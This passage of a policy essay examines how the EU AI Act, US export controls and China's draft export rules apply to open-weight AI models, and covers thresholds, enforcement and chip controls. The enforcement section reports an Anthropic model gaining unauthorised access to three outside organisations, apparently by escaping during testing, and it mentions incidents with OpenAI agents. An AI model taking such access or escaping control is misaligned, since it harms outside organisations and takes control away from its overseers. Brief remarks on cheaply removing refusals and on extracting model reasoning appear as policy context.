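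France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports revising the threshold. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although dozens of models were about to cross it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free most open models from the presumption, but by Epoch's estimate it would also free GPT-5. The Commission would then have to rely much more on designation, which takes more work for each model.

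### When someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider

A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own letters won't normally become a provider. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, far more than a hospital would use. The Commission says few modifications currently reach this threshold.

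Some users don't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it. Their limit is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore leave its users with a much stricter limit, which for Kimi K2.5 would be nearly 60 times lower.

A fine-tuner that becomes a provider must document only the changes, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new version does too, and the fine-tuner takes on the full safety duties.

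The computing test is a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing. Someone who did this to a powerful model and uploaded the result would fall far below the limit. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, since the test is only an indication and the systemic risk might have changed significantly, but it would first have to identify them. A hobbyist might not be covered even then, because the Act's definition includes only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

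### What the Omnibus agreement changed

In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. None of the changes listed in SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) affects the open-source exemption or the compute threshold. The best-known change postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to December 2027 or later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that this delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

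A recent addition to the Act could affect open image models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems made to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans supplying a system without reasonable measures to prevent it from creating such material. The Act's bans apply to open-source systems too, but it is unclear whether a filter that users can delete counts as a reasonable measure. Because the ban covers complete systems, such as apps, a developer that uploads only weights might argue that it isn't covered.

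### Weights from developers outside Europe

A Chinese or American developer becomes subject to the Act when it supplies a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Uploading the weights to a public site such as Hugging Face for download in the EU is enough. The provider is then the developer rather than the site, which only hosts the file.

A developer can avoid the Act's obligations for model providers by clearly excluding the EU, as Meta did in the licence for its multimodal Llama models. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. This rule closes a loophole, but it could leave a small European business responsible for documenting a model it didn't train.

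The AI Office can demand information from a provider, evaluate its model, and require it to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

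The AI Office can test open models more easily than closed ones, because it can download the weights without the developer's help. Withdrawing an open model from the market is much less effective, because the developer can only take down its own upload and stop selling API access in Europe. The AI Office's powers over models apply to providers, so it can't use them to make someone who only runs the model delete it. National authorities can act against European products built on the model if those products break the Act's rules for AI systems.

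A fine would also have little effect on a developer with no office, sales or assets in the EU. The open-source exemption makes enforcement even harder, because a foreign developer that qualifies doesn't need a representative in the EU whom the AI Office could contact.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A report by the nonprofit Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

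The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that hadn't published the training-content summary. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of the weights, work with outside testers and monitor use.

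Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wouldn't name the companies. Some may well publish open weights, since open developers must also publish a summary of their training content. But the Commission has since confirmed questioning only OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, and in both cases the questions are about closed models.

Those questions concern the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. An open developer that had a similar accident before publishing its weights could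 make the same argument.

In September, after further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. It hasn't announced any such order. In November it asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

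Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act, makes enforcement simpler for developers. The AI Office then focuses on whether they follow the Code, while developers who don't sign may face more requests for information. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because developers can't easily monitor open models after release, the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

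Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute. Anyone can count an open model's weights, but the number of training tokens is much harder to verify, and for a model like Muse Spark Open that number could determine whether the safety duties apply.

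## Whether governments can restrict open models

A government can stop a developer in its jurisdiction from publishing a model's weights. It can do much less about a developer in another country, and almost nothing about copies that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The table shows where the US government could act.

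| Point of control | Legal power | Whom it binds | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or licences before publication | Mostly needs a new law | American developers, and foreign ones that want to sell in the US | Publish from another country |
| Export controls at publication | Export Control Reform Act | Developers under American jurisdiction | An exemption for published software |
| Orders to hosting sites and clouds | Emergency powers over foreign technology | American companies such as Hugging Face | Foreign sites, file sharing, private hardware |
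| Bans on users, and purchasing rules | Emergency powers or a new law; the government's freedom to choose suppliers | Businesses, individuals, agencies | Run the weights privately, or use a renamed derivative |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Export controls; fraud and trade-secret law | Chip sellers, data centres, API customers | Smuggling, rented chips abroad, proxy accounts |

### Tests and licences before publication

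No federal law requires an American developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model. The framework the White House introduced in August 2026 is officially voluntary, though *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats it as compulsory in practice. Because the administration hasn't published the framework, outsiders don't know which models it covers.

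Congress could require testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes one bill, the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would run a network of vetted auditors. Under the article's own proposal, any model, Chinese or American, could enter the US market once it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. The article notes that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a content review before offering a model to the Chinese public.

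A government has strong leverage over a company that sells in its market, because it can restrict access to that market. Moonshot might submit a model for testing to keep its American API customers and the fees it hopes to collect from American hosts, but a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the United States has no American revenue to lose. Still, Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* is right that open models shouldn't be exempt from all risk rules just because banning them is a bad idea.

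A compulsory licence would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It is unclear whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to send encryption software abroad, including by posting it on the internet. A federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein* (1999) that applying this rule to source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rule. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read weights to exchange ideas, so the argument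 for protecting weights as speech is weaker.

For film licensing, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt court review, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. A testing law could easily include the first two. The third would matter most, because it would let a developer publish any model whose test results were inconclusive.

### Export controls and the June 2026 order

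On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

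The legal basis for the order was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners.

The essay's main objection is that answering a prompt may not export anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" it. A Fable user receives an answer and never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a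 skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. A company that sued on 23 June also disputes that access to a model counts as a release.

Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Foreign Policy in Focus's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as evidence that the government couldn't sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That is probably part of the explanation, but the government also got concessions. A single letter to Anthropic had made two models unavailable worldwide within hours, before any court had ruled on whether the order was lawful. No government could withdraw an open model such as Kimi K3 this way.

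The speed of the withdrawal alarmed customers abroad. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open weights to "control their fate". The order may have increased demand for models that export controls can't reach. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. The June order only affected who had easy access, and that effect lasted three weeks.

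Export law applies more clearly to a model's weights than to its answers, because giving someone the weights transfers the technology itself. But the rules exempt widely disseminated software, so an American developer could argue that releasing a model openly exempts it. The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exemption. The Biden administration issued a control on model weights in January 2025, but it covered only the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

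An export control on open weights would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open release as people now understand it. A separate Just Security article on software exports adds that such a control would do little about misuse inside the United States. It would also do little about Chinese developers, because their weights do not come from the United States.

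### Orders to hosting sites and cloud services

Hugging Face and the largest cloud companies are American, so the US government can give them orders. The most likely legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. A 2019 executive order applies it to communications technology from foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review's essay calls that order a poor fit for the June case because its drafters had imports in mind, but that objection does not apply to Chinese weights, which are imported. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the same power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, but it did not penalise people who kept using the copies they had.

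A similar order could require Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3 and American cloud companies to stop offering it. That would affect most of its American business users, since few have 64 accelerators of their own to run it on. Customers could still rent bare machines and load the weights themselves, unless cloud companies inspected what their customers were running. Such inspections would weaken the privacy that leads many customers to rent their own machines. An order would do little to restrict small models, because people can share a 17-gigabyte file on file-sharing networks or download it from a Chinese site.

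This measure works best against the largest models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous, but it is much less effective against criminals, who can use a foreign cloud.

IEEPA also has an exception that could defeat such an order. Congress barred presidents from using it to control "informational materials", such as books and films. The plaintiff who sued in June argues that Fable qualifies, and the argument for published weights seems at least as strong. In 2020 federal courts blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exception.

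### Bans on users and government purchasing

Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, and in July 2026 some officials considered measures with a similar effect. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell, and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, who is also general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, describes some of the difficulties. The drafters of a ban would have to decide how it applies to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, and a derivative hosted in Europe.

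Enforcing any ban on open models would require finding out which files people keep on private machines. The privacy that protects a patient who runs a model at home would also protect someone breaking the ban. Most of the burden would therefore fall on law-abiding companies, which would lose access to the models while their foreign competitors kept it. A July letter from Y Combinator and 178 other signatories cites a survey of founders in which nearly half of those who answered used open-weight models in their products.

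Purchasing rules are much easier to justify. The government can refuse to buy Chinese models, or prefer American ones, without telling private companies what to run. These rules bind agencies and contractors, although a contractor may not know that a supplier's product is a fine-tuned version of Qwen. The rules protect the government's systems and data but don't make it harder for anyone else to misuse the models.

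### Chips and distillation

Governments' remaining option is to slow the developers. The United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in other countries. White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil need additional licences. EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot's wait between releases could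 grow from six months to a year or more (*U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI*, 2026). The rule is too new to test these predictions.

A company can avoid export controls on chips by hiding who its customers are, buying smuggled chips, or finding ways to use fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the system meant to contain it, and that better algorithms also weaken the controls. But even a temporary delay is useful to defenders.

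Chip controls could also encourage open release. A company that is short of chips struggles to serve paying customers while it trains its next model. Publishing the weights lets others supply the chips to run the model, and still brings the developer attention and investors.

Distillation is harder to police by law. Prosecutors can charge people for using fake accounts and, in some cases, for stealing trade secrets, but most of the suspects are in China. Just Security's article on Chinese models suggests that companies complain to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. That would probably fail for downloads, because a federal appeals court held in a 2015 case about digital models of teeth that the commission's power covers physical articles, not files sent over the internet.

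Closed developers can do more themselves to limit distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier turns in a conversation, which had helped some of them extract its models' reasoning. But a distiller with thousands of accounts can still collect ordinary answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes these defences and the November rule together as a serious threat to Chinese developers.

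### What Washington has chosen so far

The Trump administration at first supported open models. Under its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the federal government was to create a supportive environment for them because they could become worldwide standards. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

Chinese progress made that position less comfortable. By June 2026, a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After Kimi K3 appeared, officials considered an emergency declaration, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Treasury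 Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. He also wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones, though Axios noted that detailed standards for American models didn't yet exist.

In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that some listings seemed certain. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had listed nobody over distillation and was relying instead on purchasing bans and support for American open models. A listing would have restricted what American firms could sell to Moonshot, but it would not have stopped Americans from downloading Moonshot's weights.

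Washington has therefore tightened its chip rule and avoided measures against published weights. This priority is sensible because the chip rule restricts Chinese developers without taking existing models away from American users. However, developers can still release models on Hugging Face that were trained before the rule or on Chinese chips.

### Xi's speech and Webster's reading

The Chinese government has more power over the leading open models than the US government does, because most of the developers are in China. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Many listeners concluded that China had committed to open weights.

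Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks this reads too much into one line. Xi offered four views on AI. In the first he favoured openness, but in the second he called for awareness of risk and "security and controllability", and he ended the speech by warning about loss of control. Chinese leaders have long demanded both development and security. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, which predates today's language models. Webster concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two aims.

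He doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models, since anyone trying to reach many Chinese citizens online has to pass identity checks and surveillance. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change officials' minds. The government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so its decision not to stop Kimi K3's release suggests that officials found the risk acceptable. They could decide differently about a more capable model.

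### The October draft on technology exports

Chinese officials were already discussing limits before Xi spoke. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to their best models (CNAS, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release.

On 16 October the ministry and its science counterpart proposed export controls on 40 technologies. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 involve AI, and DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that these include top-ranked foundation models. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating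 malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

China's draft rules cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempt access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In June, Washington had treated API access itself as an export. If the final Chinese rules keep this exemption and treat a public download as an export, a company could sell foreigners access to its best model but would need permission to give them the weights. That would push Chinese developers towards the business model of OpenAI and Anthropic.

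The draft is not a general ban. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) said that control doesn't mean prohibition in most cases. The ministries took comments until 15 November before finalising it, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during that period. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, nevertheless expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. That seems more likely than not, because the companies also have commercial reasons to close them, and Kimi K3's licence already requires large hosts to negotiate. But China could keep publishing less capable models, as OpenAI has done with gpt-oss.

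### What other countries would lose

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October 2026, treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's support for open weights and considers the effect on "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign supplier. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, which its author compiled with CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon. Fifty of the projects are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. Nineteen of the 40 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and four did both. Therefore, 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on someone else's decision to publish weights.

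These projects would keep the weights they have. If only the Chinese releases stopped, the projects could switch to American or European models, but would at first fall about three months further behind, judging by the gap between Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. If American companies also stopped publishing, as Meta did for six months, a government would have to pay to train its own models or buy access through an API. Using an API would send its citizens' data to a foreign company and leave the service exposed to an order like the one in June.

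Using Chinese weights doesn't remove dependence either. A Lawfare article on China's AI strategy compares them to the cheap telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its network. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* similarly warns Europe against swapping one dependency for another. The telephone comparison overstates the dependence created by the weights themselves, which run on anyone's hardware and need no maintenance contract. It fits better where a country also rents Chinese cloud services to run them.

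China would lose some goodwill if it closed its models. The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and Xi promised to help developing countries build their AI capacity, according to the Atlantic Council. China would keep much of that promise if it continued to publish mid-range models. A ministry that wants a chatbot in its own language might hardly notice the loss of stronger models. The loss would matter more to a hospital network or power company under cyberattack, because the draft restricts technology for finding security flaws. In July, Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 when American models refused to help.
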